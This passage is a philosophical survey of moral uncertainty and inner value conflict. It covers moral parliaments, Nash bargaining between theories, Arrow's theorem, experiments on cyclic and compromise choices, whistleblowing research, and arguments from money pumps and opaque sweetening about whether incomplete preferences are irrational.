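If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dinner most likely to be permissible, she would order the clam linguine. Newberry and Ord think that her parliament would probably settle on the lentil curry, the dinner least likely to be permissible. Of its 100 delegates, 60 would strongly oppose the pie and 10 would strongly oppose the linguine, but none would strongly oppose the curry. The parliament can therefore take account of how much is at stake according to each view without measuring all the views on one scale.

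But the official is not dividing credence between theories, so it is unclear how to fill the seats. To give loyalty 40 seats out of 100, the official would need to know how important loyalty is, which is part of what the official does not know. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a variant in which each theory gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, and representatives of the theories then bargain. This works better for decisions about time or money, which people can divide, than for deciding whether to report a friend.

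### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace voting with a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. The abstract of a later version, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), describes the process as bargaining "among different internal parts of the agent", each committed to a different moral theory.

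The formula starts from a "disagreement point", which is what each side would get if they failed to agree. If an option gives the two sides u₁ and u₂, and they would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, the formula selects the option with the highest value of:

(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − p)

The exponent p is the person's credence in the first theory. An option is eligible only if neither side would do better at the disagreement point. Lotteries between options also count as options.

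Suppose the official can stay silent (A), report at once (B), or give the friend a week to confess before reporting (C). The scores for loyalty and the common good are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.7, 0.6) for C. If the two sides have equal exponents, the exponents do not affect which product is highest, so we can multiply the two gains directly. If both sides would get 0 without an agreement, the product is 0 for A and B, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for C. No lottery over these options has a higher product, so C is the formula's solution.

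Now suppose that an official who cannot decide will dither until an auditor discovers the theft, too late to recover the money. Loyalty might then score 0.5, because the official has neither betrayed the friend nor helped, and the common good would score 0. The product of C's gains over these scores falls to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A lottery that picks A with probability 1/6 and C with probability 5/6 has expected scores of 0.75 for loyalty and 0.5 for the common good. The product of its gains is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, the highest available. The official should therefore roll a die, keep silent on a six, and otherwise give the friend a week.

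Other disagreement points lead to other results:

| Without an agreement | Disagreement point | What the formula selects |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets the worst score on offer | (0, 0) | C |
| Loyalty gets half, the common good nothing | (0.5, 0) | A with probability 1/6, C with probability 5/6 |
| The common good gets half, loyalty nothing | (0, 0.5) | B with probability 3/8, C with probability 5/8 |
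| A coin toss decides between A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | B with probability 1/56, C with probability 55/56 |

The formula has the advantage of needing no common scale. If we multiply all the common good's scores by 10, every product also becomes 10 times as large, and the same option wins. Adding the scores instead requires the scale k from the discussion of moral uncertainty, and C then wins only if a unit of the common good is worth between 0.5 and 1.75 units of loyalty.

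The formula needs a disagreement point, which is what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about this. They list several natural candidates and find none of them uniquely compelling. If Sotala's factions are real parts of the brain, there could be such a fact, because the disagreement point could be what the official does when unable to decide. But then the outcome would depend partly on habit. Loyalty would have a stronger bargaining position in an official who tends to freeze under pressure than in one who tends to blurt things out, and it is hard to believe that a tendency to freeze makes silence more justified. A bargaining model of this kind might therefore predict what a torn person will do without showing which option is better.

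### Bargaining over several decisions

The result also depends on how many decisions the sides bargain over at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between spending a million dollars on homeless people and spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. Her credence is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the spending decision matters more, and a common-sense theory, on which the decision about killing matters more.

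| | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the two decisions separately, the formula requires a coin toss for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected score is 0 on both theories. If she takes the decisions together, the formula selects letting two die and reducing extinction risk. This scores 9 on both theories, because it follows each theory on the question that matters more under that theory.

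Sotala's conflict might allow a similar trade. He could have kept working to prevent human extinction while giving part of his salary to a charity that reduces suffering. But people cannot bargain over all the decisions of a lifetime at once, and the formula gives different answers depending on which decisions are grouped together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem because there is no special reason to prefer any one of the smaller groupings.

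Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that the formula matches how people feel about compromise. James has a charity budget and is torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in his position want to divide the money. With equal credences, and with each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, the formula favours an even split, but it rates tossing a coin to decide which cause gets the whole budget as equally good. They suspect that people who want to split the money would not be just as happy to toss a coin.

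In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published article (2024), they leave open which of the two is better.

### Voting inside one person

Factions that vote on two options at a time can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three equally strong values rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three values favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. The person's choices form a cycle, even though each value's ranking is consistent. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect of moral parliaments, because a person who makes decisions one at a time may end up with a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series.

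Majority voting is not the only rule with such problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about how societies combine the preferences of their members, and it applies equally to a person who combines the rankings of two or more values. When there are at least three options, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent overall ranking, however each value ranks the options.
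- If every value ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of any two options depends only on how each value ranks those two.
- No single value always gets its way.

An official who kept to the first three conditions would always have to put the same value first. Putting loyalty first would mean shielding a friend who had left a clinic without medicines, while putting the common good first would mean reporting a friend over a box of pens.

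Arrow's theorem uses only the order of the options under each value. Most people also have some idea of how much better one option is than another, and a rule that uses this information can let a large loss to the public outweigh a small breach of loyalty. But the information helps only if people can compare strengths across values or have some other point of reference, such as Nash's disagreement point. So a person with several values may still be able to rank the options, but the theorem shows that they need more information than the order under each value.

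### Cycles in people's choices

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, looked for circular preferences in individuals. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was the most intelligent, the second the most beautiful and the third the richest, and he arranged their other qualities so that each would beat one rival on two of the three criteria:

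| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | First partner | Second partner | Third partner |
| Beauty | Second partner | Third partner | First partner |
| Wealth | Third partner | First partner | Second partner |

Seventeen of the students preferred the first partner to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. May attributed this to their choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria, which amounts to a majority vote among the criteria.

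Some cycles would occur by chance, because the students could not answer that they were indifferent. But if all 62 had chosen at random, we would expect about eight cycles in each direction, whereas all 17 observed cycles ran in the direction May's explanation predicts. This is fairly good evidence that these students were not adding up fixed scores for each partner. It is weaker evidence for factions, since a person can use "pick whoever wins on more counts" as a rule of thumb without any inner struggle. The other 45 students showed no cycle, and none of the choices was about morality or had real consequences.

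May's students also chose only once between each pair, which makes it hard to distinguish a stable cycle from a slip. Regenwetter and colleagues designed a stricter test for moral judgements in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*. Their participants judged violations of principles such as loyalty, fairness and care for other people's physical well-being. The researchers compared each person's choices with three models:

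- The person has one fixed ranking but makes errors, following the ranking at least half the time for every pair.
- The person has one fixed ranking and makes very few errors.
- The person has several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each choice.

The choices of all 28 participants were consistent with both the model of a noisy fixed ranking and the model of several rankings. The model with few errors did poorly, and a statistical comparison favoured rankings that vary from one choice to another.

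This result counts against the idea that the mind decides moral questions by majority vote, at least for the violations in the test, because majority voting could produce stable cycles like the ones May found. It also counts against the idea that factions with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB take equal turns deciding. Such factions would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which fits a model with several rankings but not a model with one fixed ranking and some noise.

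However, the result is compatible with factions whose rankings are more alike. We would expect the evidence for varying rankings if different factions prevailed on different occasions, but also if a single weighing system's weights shifted with mood or attention. Both explanations would produce the same choices, so a test of whether choices form a ranking cannot distinguish them.

Averaging can also create a ranking that was not in the original answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 12 sets each of similar choices. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a noisy fixed ranking, but when the researchers averaged each model's answers, the averages for four of the five models fitted one. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's separate sets.

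An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person has these chances of preferring each option on two different days:

| Choice | Monday | Tuesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

On Monday the person usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. On Tuesday each of these preferences is reversed. Averaged over the two days, the person's choices show a consistent preference for A over B over C, which the person did not have on either day. Researchers who study people usually have to estimate how often someone prefers one option to another from repeated choices, so they could also find a consistent ranking that the person never had if the person's preferences change between sessions.

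### Compromises and stakes

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) argue that the mind may have evolved a system for making moral trade-offs. Such a system would strike a balance, whereas in a struggle for power we might expect the strongest faction to get everything it wants. They reason that our ancestors' cooperative way of life gave them many responsibilities to others, which often conflicted. Balancing these responsibilities would often have served our ancestors' survival and reproduction better than neglecting one completely.

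To test this, Guzmán and colleagues used a dilemma that allowed intermediate answers, and they varied the stakes. Many earlier dilemmas, such as whether to push someone in front of a trolley, allow only two answers and so cannot reveal a preference for compromise. The researchers found that people did choose compromises, and that their judgements responded consistently to changes in the stakes.

This is good evidence against a winner-takes-all struggle, and it suggests that people can trade values off intuitively without working out an exchange rate. But factions that bargained by Nash's formula would behave much the same way. As long as the disagreement point and the exponents stayed fixed, they would always maximise the same product, so their choices would be as consistent as those of a single system.

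A poor compromise is a better test. Suppose the official's middle option scored only 0.4 for each value, perhaps because the friend could spend most of the money during a week's delay and would still be reported. Adding the two scores at a fixed exchange rate would never favour this option, because either silence or reporting has a higher total at every rate. Newberry and Ord think that people are still drawn to middle options when each extreme is barely acceptable to one side, and they count the parliament's ability to select such options in its favour.

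Even this would not prove that there are factions, because a single system can favour compromise if each further gain in a value matters less than the one before. For example, if each value contributes the square root of its score, the middle option is worth about 1.26, while silence and reporting are worth 1 each. People who choose poor compromises may therefore still be weighing their values, though not at a fixed exchange rate.

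### Whistleblowing, fairness and loyalty

The closest evidence to the official's case comes from research on whistleblowing. Reviews of earlier studies had found no consistent link between people's moral values and their willingness to report wrongdoing. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) proposed that this willingness depends on how people trade fairness off against loyalty, and supported this with five studies. In the first, people who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report unethical behaviour.

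Such a correlation might only mean that some other trait, such as distrust of groups, affects both people's values and their willingness to report. The experiments address this problem because they changed the balance between fairness and loyalty, and whistleblowing changed with it. In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz and colleagues caution that a five-minute writing task would not by itself make government contractors leak secrets.

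These experiments come close to showing what Sotala meant by tipping the balance of power, because a brief exercise can strengthen one side of a conflict without adding any facts about the case. But the exercise might just as well have changed the weights in a single system by drawing attention to one value. Either way, the findings are a reason for the official to be cautious about trusting a strong feeling in favour of one option. If writing about fairness for five minutes would have produced the opposite feeling, the strength of the feeling is poor evidence of which option is better.

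The article also suggests persuading people who prize loyalty above everything else by presenting whistleblowing as "larger loyalty" to the greater good. This would clarify the value for an official who already thought of loyalty as including the public. But if the official had always meant loyalty to particular people, it would change the value, and calling the report loyal might only hide the loss of that original loyalty.

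van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) have since argued that whistleblowing also involves conflicts between different loyalties. They find that people's decisions depend on how abstractly they think about the situation, and suggest that drawing employees' attention to the larger groups they belong to may remove some of the barriers to reporting. The official is loyal to a friend, but perhaps also to colleagues and to the town that the fund serves.

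If loyalty can favour both silence and reporting, the official has no single loyalty faction to strengthen or remove. We could divide loyalty into one faction for friends and another for the town, but if every new reason counts as evidence of another faction, the faction picture no longer predicts anything. Its defenders need an independent way to identify a faction, such as showing that a particular set of intuitions strengthens and weakens together.

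### Uncertainty and ambivalence

Other research examines how people understand being torn. In *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (2024), Maximilian Theisen reports that people's uncertainty about moral cases has separate dimensions for facts and for values. In one study, 265 people described a case from their own experience and rated aspects of their uncertainty about it. In another, 402 people rated prepared scenarios that varied in how clear the consequences were and how much values conflicted. Uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty about how to evaluate them were again distinct.

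This gives some support to Sotala's claim that writers on moral uncertainty had mixed different things together. People seem able to tell "I don't know what would happen to my friend" from "I don't know whether my friend should come first". But the finding concerns how people rate their uncertainty and does not show what produces it. Someone could say they did not know which value should come first either because a single system lacked a precise weight or because two factions were evenly matched.

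Theisen then asked what people take this second kind of uncertainty to be. In one study, most of them interpreted it as ambivalence, which fits a conflict within the person better than ignorance of a moral fact. Fewer did so after he reworded the question, so the size of the majority partly reflects his original wording. Even a large and stable majority would not settle the philosophical question, because people who feel ambivalent may still be missing a fact about which value has priority.

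He also found that people do not think moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. It is therefore doubtful that they share the assumption, made by MacAskill and other defenders of expected choiceworthiness, that uncertainty about values should affect a decision in the same way as uncertainty about facts.

### What forced choices hide

Experiments that make people pick one of two options can miss an inner conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study this problem because designers of automated systems often use such choices to learn what people value. In their model, a person has several weighted priorities. The model adds up the support for each option separately instead of combining everything into one score.

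The total support for one option is s⁺, and the total support for the other is s⁻. The person is indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ is below some threshold, because nothing important is at stake. The person is in conflict if the sum is above that threshold but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is small relative to the sum. Otherwise the person has a clear preference. In the table, the threshold is 0.1, and a difference is small if it is less than a fifth of the sum.

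| Support for one option (s⁺) | Support for the other (s⁻) | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.06 | Conflict |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | Preference |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Indifference |

Standard models of choice use only the difference, so they treat all three people alike. They would predict that each is slightly more likely to choose the first option, and would attribute any hesitation to random error. In Flanigan and Si's examples, someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers may be in conflict.

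To see how common indecision is, researchers examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependant who would live 10 more years and a patient without dependants who would live 20, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 showed some sign of indecision at least once, and eight did so in at least two of their three choices. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which can also occur when someone is just thinking aloud, so these figures probably overstate how often people were deeply torn.

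The model falls between the faction picture and a single weighing system. It keeps the support for each option separate, as the faction picture does, but also gives every priority a weight on a common scale. A person can therefore be in conflict even when the total slightly favours one option, so feeling torn does not prove that the weights are missing or that the person has incomplete preferences.

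In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that a system could learn people's priorities from considerably fewer questions if people could report conflict or indifference instead of having to choose an option. A report of conflict shows that the person has strong priorities favouring each option and that these nearly balance, which a forced choice would hide.

Some priorities may not show up in single choices. Suppose a woman has two gifts to give, one at a time, and each can go to her brother or to a stranger. She cares a great deal about equal shares and slightly more about her brother than about the stranger. Equality favours neither person when either gift is considered alone, because the equal choice depends on who gets the other gift. If she has to answer about each gift separately, her slight preference for her brother may decide both answers. Someone who inferred her values from these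 answers would conclude that her brother should get both gifts, which is the kind of result she most wants to avoid.

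## Is it irrational to leave a conflict unsettled?

The woman with two gifts could reach a result she would have rejected, because she made her choices one at a time. Decision theorists use a similar danger to argue against leaving conflicts unsettled. People who leave some options unranked can make a series of choices that each look permissible and finish with something worse than they started with. On this argument, rationality requires a complete ranking, so an official who thinks that neither silence nor reporting is better would still have to prefer one of them or be exactly indifferent.

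### The completeness axiom

According to expected utility theory, a rational agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this pattern if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One is transitivity: an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. Two others, independence and continuity, concern gambles. The fourth is completeness:

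*For any two options X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or likes Y at least as much as X.*

If both halves are true, the agent is indifferent. If only one is, the agent has a strict preference. The axiom excludes a "preferential gap", in which neither half is true. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that this idealisation was appropriate or even convenient.

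An agent who has two values but no exact weighting between them violates the completeness axiom. For example, someone who can say only that w, the weight of suffering, lies between 5 and 15 neither prefers one of worlds A and B nor is indifferent between them.

Having to choose between two options doesn't give someone a preference between them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might pick one arbitrarily, and still have no preference if the egg came with an extra dollar. If they had been indifferent, the dollar would have made them prefer the egg. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add that people who have to choose between options they cannot compare may later reverse their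 choices, and so look irrational to an observer.

The axiom also doesn't require anyone to have considered every pair of options. Johan Gustafsson, the main defender of the argument for completeness, compares an agent to a calculator, which can work out a sum without having stored the answer. The official violates completeness only if they would still have no ranking after comparing silence with reporting.

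### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with a job candidate in 1955 whose preferences go in a circle. The candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 but would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and they prefer the original offer to the associate professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original offer back and is $60 poorer.

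Incomplete preferences can lead to a loss even when they aren't circular. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but ranks neither of them against B. The agent may swap A+ for B, and later swap B for A. They now have A, although they could have kept A+.

The official could suffer this kind of loss without anyone exploiting them. If they report the theft on Monday, the fund will recover all the money. If they wait until Friday, it will recover £50 less, and nothing else will differ. The official prefers reporting on Monday to reporting on Friday, but ranks neither against silence. They let Monday pass to protect the friend, then change their mind and report on Friday. The friend is no better off than if the official had reported on Monday, and the fund is £50 worse off. The official knew all this in advance, so the loss did not come from ignorance.

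Nothing forced the official to report on Friday, though. They could have stayed silent and avoided an outcome worse than the one they gave up. Gustafsson therefore has to show that the official went wrong somewhere:

1. Letting Monday pass and then reporting on Friday is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If a sequence is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational (assuming that the agent's beliefs and preferences are not).
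3. The choice on Friday is not irrational. A Monday report is no longer possible, and the official does not prefer silence to a late report.
4. So letting Monday pass was irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later.
6. So letting Monday pass was irrational even if the official stays silent on Friday.

Wlodek Rabinowicz challenges the second step. The official might be undecided between two complete rankings, one with silence at the top and one with silence at the bottom. The first supports letting Monday pass, and the second supports reporting on Friday. Each ranking counts against doing both, so the sequence seems irrational although neither choice is. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence would be useless if no choice in it was wrong, because people can act only at particular moments.

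The conclusion implies that an official whose only chance to report is on Monday may stay silent, but one who also has a slightly worse chance on Friday must report on Monday. It is hard to see why a later option that the official need not take should remove the freedom to protect the friend.

### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson uses this conclusion to build a money pump that does force a loss. It relies on a rule of precaution: do not pass up an option if going on could leave you with something worse and could not leave you with something you prefer. Suppose Maya, who ranks no legal career against any musical one, receives these offers in order and knows them all in advance:

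| Stage | Maya can stop and take | If she goes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with a £50 bonus | Stage 2 |
| 2 | Law with no bonus | Stage 3 |
| 3 | Music with a £50 bonus | Stage 4 |
| 4 | Law with a £100 bonus, or music with no bonus | – |

She reasons backwards from the last stage. At stage 4 she might take either career. Going on at stage 3 could therefore leave her with music and no bonus, and could not get her anything she prefers to music with £50, so by precaution she would stop there. At stage 2, she would therefore be choosing between law with no bonus and music with £50, and might take either. Going on at stage 1 could then leave her with law and no bonus, and could not get her anything she prefers to law with £50. So she stops at once and takes law with £50, although she could have had law with £100 by going on each time and choosing law at the end.

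The natural response is that Maya should go on and choose law. She loses £50 only because she does not count on herself to avoid music with no bonus at stage 4. Gustafsson thinks she has no basis for counting on this, since she will have no preference between the two options when she gets there.

### Refusing anything worse than an option already passed up

Thornley proposes that agents with incomplete preferences follow a policy of never choosing an option that they like less than one they have already turned down. If Maya reaches stage 4, she has turned down music with £50, so under this policy she will not take music with no bonus. She can therefore safely go on to stage 4 and take law with £100. She could also stop at stage 3 with music and £50, which is not worse than anything she could have had.

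Thornley shows that the policy never makes agents act against their preferences, assuming that strict preferences are transitive and that agents know what choices are coming and can predict how they will respond. If the policy did make an agent act against their preferences, it would have to rule out one remaining option, Y, because Y is worse than X, which the agent turned down, and leave only Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. But an agent who foresaw that everything ahead was worse than X would not have turned X down.

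In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) develops a similar rule for whole plans. Of the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule avoid sure losses and do not miss sure gains, even when they are uncertain what will happen. The second guarantee matters because a person who swaps only when they strictly prefer the new option can miss a gain. If they hold A and could swap it for B, then B for A+, they will refuse the first swap and never get A+.

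Petersen argues that such a rule does not slowly turn into a complete ranking, a worry that arises because each choice rules out others. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick the hay arbitrarily. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. When agents face options they had not foreseen, the rule can make them behave as if they had ranked some pairs of options, but Petersen proves that there is a permanent limit to this effect.

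### Choices that depend on the past

A drawback of these rules is that what a person may do depends on what they have already passed up. If a colleague with the same values as the official first learns of the theft on Friday, the colleague may report it or stay silent, but the official, who could have reported it on Monday and didn't, has to stay silent. It would be hard to explain to the people who rely on the fund that the official may not report the theft now because it would have been better to do so on Monday.

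Gustafsson objects to such rules because he thinks only the options still open should guide a choice, and on Friday the lost £50 is a sunk cost. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to keep to a plan whenever they did not prefer to depart from it. But he sees nothing irrational in departing from a plan when they have no preference for keeping to it.

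Defenders can answer that the policy does the official no harm, because it only rules out one of two options and the official preferred neither to the other. This answer works if the official correctly foresaw Friday's choice. But if the theft turns out to be larger than they thought, they may come to prefer a late report to silence, and Thornley's policy, applied rigidly, would forbid the report. A sensible policy would have to stop applying when important new facts appear.

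Some choices should depend on earlier ones. If the woman with two gifts has given the first to her brother, she has a good reason to give the second to the stranger. Gustafsson can accept this because he treats fairness as part of the outcome. In his version, a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat cares about giving it fairly, not just about who gets it. The official's missed chance is different because, on Friday, it doesn't matter for either loyalty or the common good.

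The money pump therefore shows that an agent cannot leave options unranked, judge each choice only by what is still possible, and be sure to avoid foreseeable loss all at once. Thornley and Petersen give up judging choices only by what is still possible. They aimed to show that capable artificial agents could have incomplete preferences, so they need only a workable policy. Gustafsson makes the stronger claim that incomplete preferences are irrational, which follows only if it is a defect to judge choices by more than what is still possible. That seems a minor defect when the agent has no preference between the options anyway.

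### A set of utility functions that must agree

Without completeness, no single utility function can represent the agent's preferences, but a set of them can. If the agent's weight for suffering lies between 5 and 15, each permitted weight w gives one function, which values a world at its happiness minus w times its suffering. The agent prefers one world to another if the first has the higher value at every permitted weight. If the order depends on the weight, the pair is unranked. Mathematicians and economists have derived such sets from axioms. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, removes completeness from a standard list of axioms and shows that a convex set of expected utilities represents preferences that satisfy the rest. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. For example, an equal mixture of the functions for weights 5 and 15 is the function for a weight of 10.

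This describes what the person prefers but not what they may choose when the functions disagree. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an option is admissible if it is best on at least one permitted weighting. As London and Mohseni explain, he applied this rule both to people who have had too little time to reconcile their values and to people whose values have no single rate of exchange. If several options are admissible, the person can use secondary values to choose between them. For instance, an official who finds both silence and reporting admissible might choose whichever is easier to undo.

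Levi's rule is stricter than a ban on choosing something worse than another option. Ryan Doody illustrates the difference in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* with three desserts. Apple pie is the most delicious, blueberries are the healthiest, and a cantaloupe cake is slightly healthier than the pie and slightly more delicious than the blueberries. To put numbers on this:

| Dessert | Health | Taste |
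|---|---|---|
| Apple pie | 0 | 10 |
| Blueberries | 10 | 0 |
| Cantaloupe cake | 1 | 1 |

If health has a weight of v, between 0 and 1, and taste has a weight of 1 − v, the cake is worth 1 whatever v is. It beats the pie if v is above 0.9 and the blueberries if v is below 0.1, so neither alternative is better than the cake at every weight. But the cake doesn't beat both at any single weight, so Levi's rule excludes it. The rule would also exclude the official's poor compromise, the middle option that no exchange rate favours. Someone who thinks a decent choice should give each value something will find the rule too strict.

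Levi's rule can also prevent the official's loss if the official applies it to plans. Waiting until Friday and then reporting is never the best plan, because reporting on Monday is better at every weight. But if the official applies the rule afresh on Friday, a late report is admissible again.

### An extra dollar in one of two boxes

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble in a single choice if it involves risk. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers people who remain torn between two things even after one is slightly improved, an attitude he says can amount to "tortured ambivalence". His puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, involves two boxes. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which box gets a voucher for a skiing holiday and which gets one for a beach holiday. You don't know how the coin landed, and you rank neither holiday above the other, even if one comes with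 an extra dollar. Someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes, and the question is whether you must take that box.

One answer is yes. Both boxes give you an even chance of each holiday, and the first also gives you a dollar. Every utility function in your set agrees, however it ranks the holidays. We can check this by replacing the holidays with worlds A and B and the dollar with 10 units of happiness:

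| Box | Heads | Tails | Expected value at w = 5 | Expected value at w = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A + 10 | B + 10 | 310 | −290 |
| Second | B | A | 300 | −300 |

The first box is better by 10 at these weights and at every weight between them. Hare cautiously favours this answer, which he derives from a theory he calls "prospectism".

The other answer is that you may take either box. If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between skiing plus a dollar and the beach, and you have no preference. If it landed tails, you are choosing between the beach plus a dollar and skiing, and again you have no preference. You know that you would have no preference if you could see inside the boxes, so it seems strange that you should have to take the first one because you can't.

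Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that people cannot always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information. Suppose exactly one of two boxes contains a dollar, and each is equally likely to be the one. You know you would not be indifferent between them if you saw inside, but you should be indifferent now. Francis and Gustafsson also consider the reasons behind the preferences. If the prizes are careers as a lawyer and a poet, the boxes are equal in expected fulfilment and the first box has a higher expected salary, so nothing you care about favours the second box overall.

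They then argue that it cannot matter to you which side of the coin goes with which prize. Consider an apple, an orange and some poison, which is worse than either fruit in every way. If a coin toss decides whether you get the apple or the poison, you should not care which of them goes with heads. The same is true of the orange and the poison. Now imagine three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
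|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one before it only by a swap between poison and a fruit, so you should be indifferent between each gamble and the next and, by transitivity, between the first and the last. The first and last differ only in which fruit comes with state 1 and which with state 2. If we ignore state 3, where they give the same result, you should not care which fruit goes with which state. By the same reasoning, you should not mind swapping the two holidays in the second box, so that each side of the coin gives the same holiday in both boxes. The first box would then be better by a dollar however the coin landed.

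Doody gives the best reason to resist. Prospectism sometimes requires an option that cannot turn out better than another and might turn out worse. Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, B+ is slightly better than B, and you rank neither A nor A+ against B or B+:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B+ |

The second gamble offers the better set of prizes, since it has B+ where the first has B, so prospectism requires you to choose it. Yet the first gives you something you prefer in state 1 and nothing you like less in states 2 and 3. Doody thinks it implausible that choosing the first would be irrational. But a rule that you should prefer a gamble whenever it is sometimes better and never worse would make your preferences circular. If the second gamble had B instead of B+, and a third gave B, A and A+ in the three states, the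 rule would require you to prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Doody avoids the circle by claiming only that choosing such a gamble is permissible, but the person's preferences then give little guidance about which to choose.

Taking the sweetened box seems better for someone who thinks of their conflict as a range of weights, since every weight they allow supports it. Someone who denies that weights represent their values at all has less reason to accept that calculation, and would have to reject a step in the argument about the fruit, perhaps the assumption that we can ignore states in which two gambles give the same result. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) weakens a related axiom to save the principle that a gamble is preferable only if at least one of its outcomes is preferable to some outcome of the other.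 Francis and Gustafsson think this principle is false. Suppose a job pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday, and the alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5. The fixed package is better on average in both respects, so someone could reasonably prefer it to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

### Whether avoiding loss is a reason to change one's values

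The official could avoid the money pump by adopting a fixed priority. They would stay silent on both days if loyalty came first, and report on Monday if the common good did. Either priority prevents the loss of £50, so avoiding that loss is no reason to choose one over the other. Similarly, someone torn over the two worlds could fix w at 5 or at 15 and be equally safe from the pump. Avoiding loss is an instrumental reason to have some ranking or policy, but it does not show which one is right.

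Gustafsson argues that the loss reveals a fault in the structure of the preferences, so his case does not depend on this instrumental reason. He says money-pump arguments are not meant to show that orderly preferences are useful, or that anyone is likely to meet a money pump. But even if he is right, the official only has to rank silence and reporting in some order, or be indifferent between them, to remove the fault.

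The threat of loss is usually a weak reason to alter one's values, because a policy prevents the same loss while leaving both values as they were. Adopting a fixed weight would also settle far more choices than necessary. At w = 5, the person would have to choose A even if B gained 390 units of happiness, and at w = 15 they would have to choose B even if A gained 390. They would give up their freedom in all those cases to avoid losing 10 units in one.

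It may also be too early to rank the values. London and Mohseni point out that the standard arguments for maximising expected utility depend on the agent's values already being stable. An official who puts loyalty first tonight just to stop wavering may end an inquiry that would have shown what loyalty requires. The £50 is a reason to want a ranking soon, but it is not evidence about how much the friend matters.

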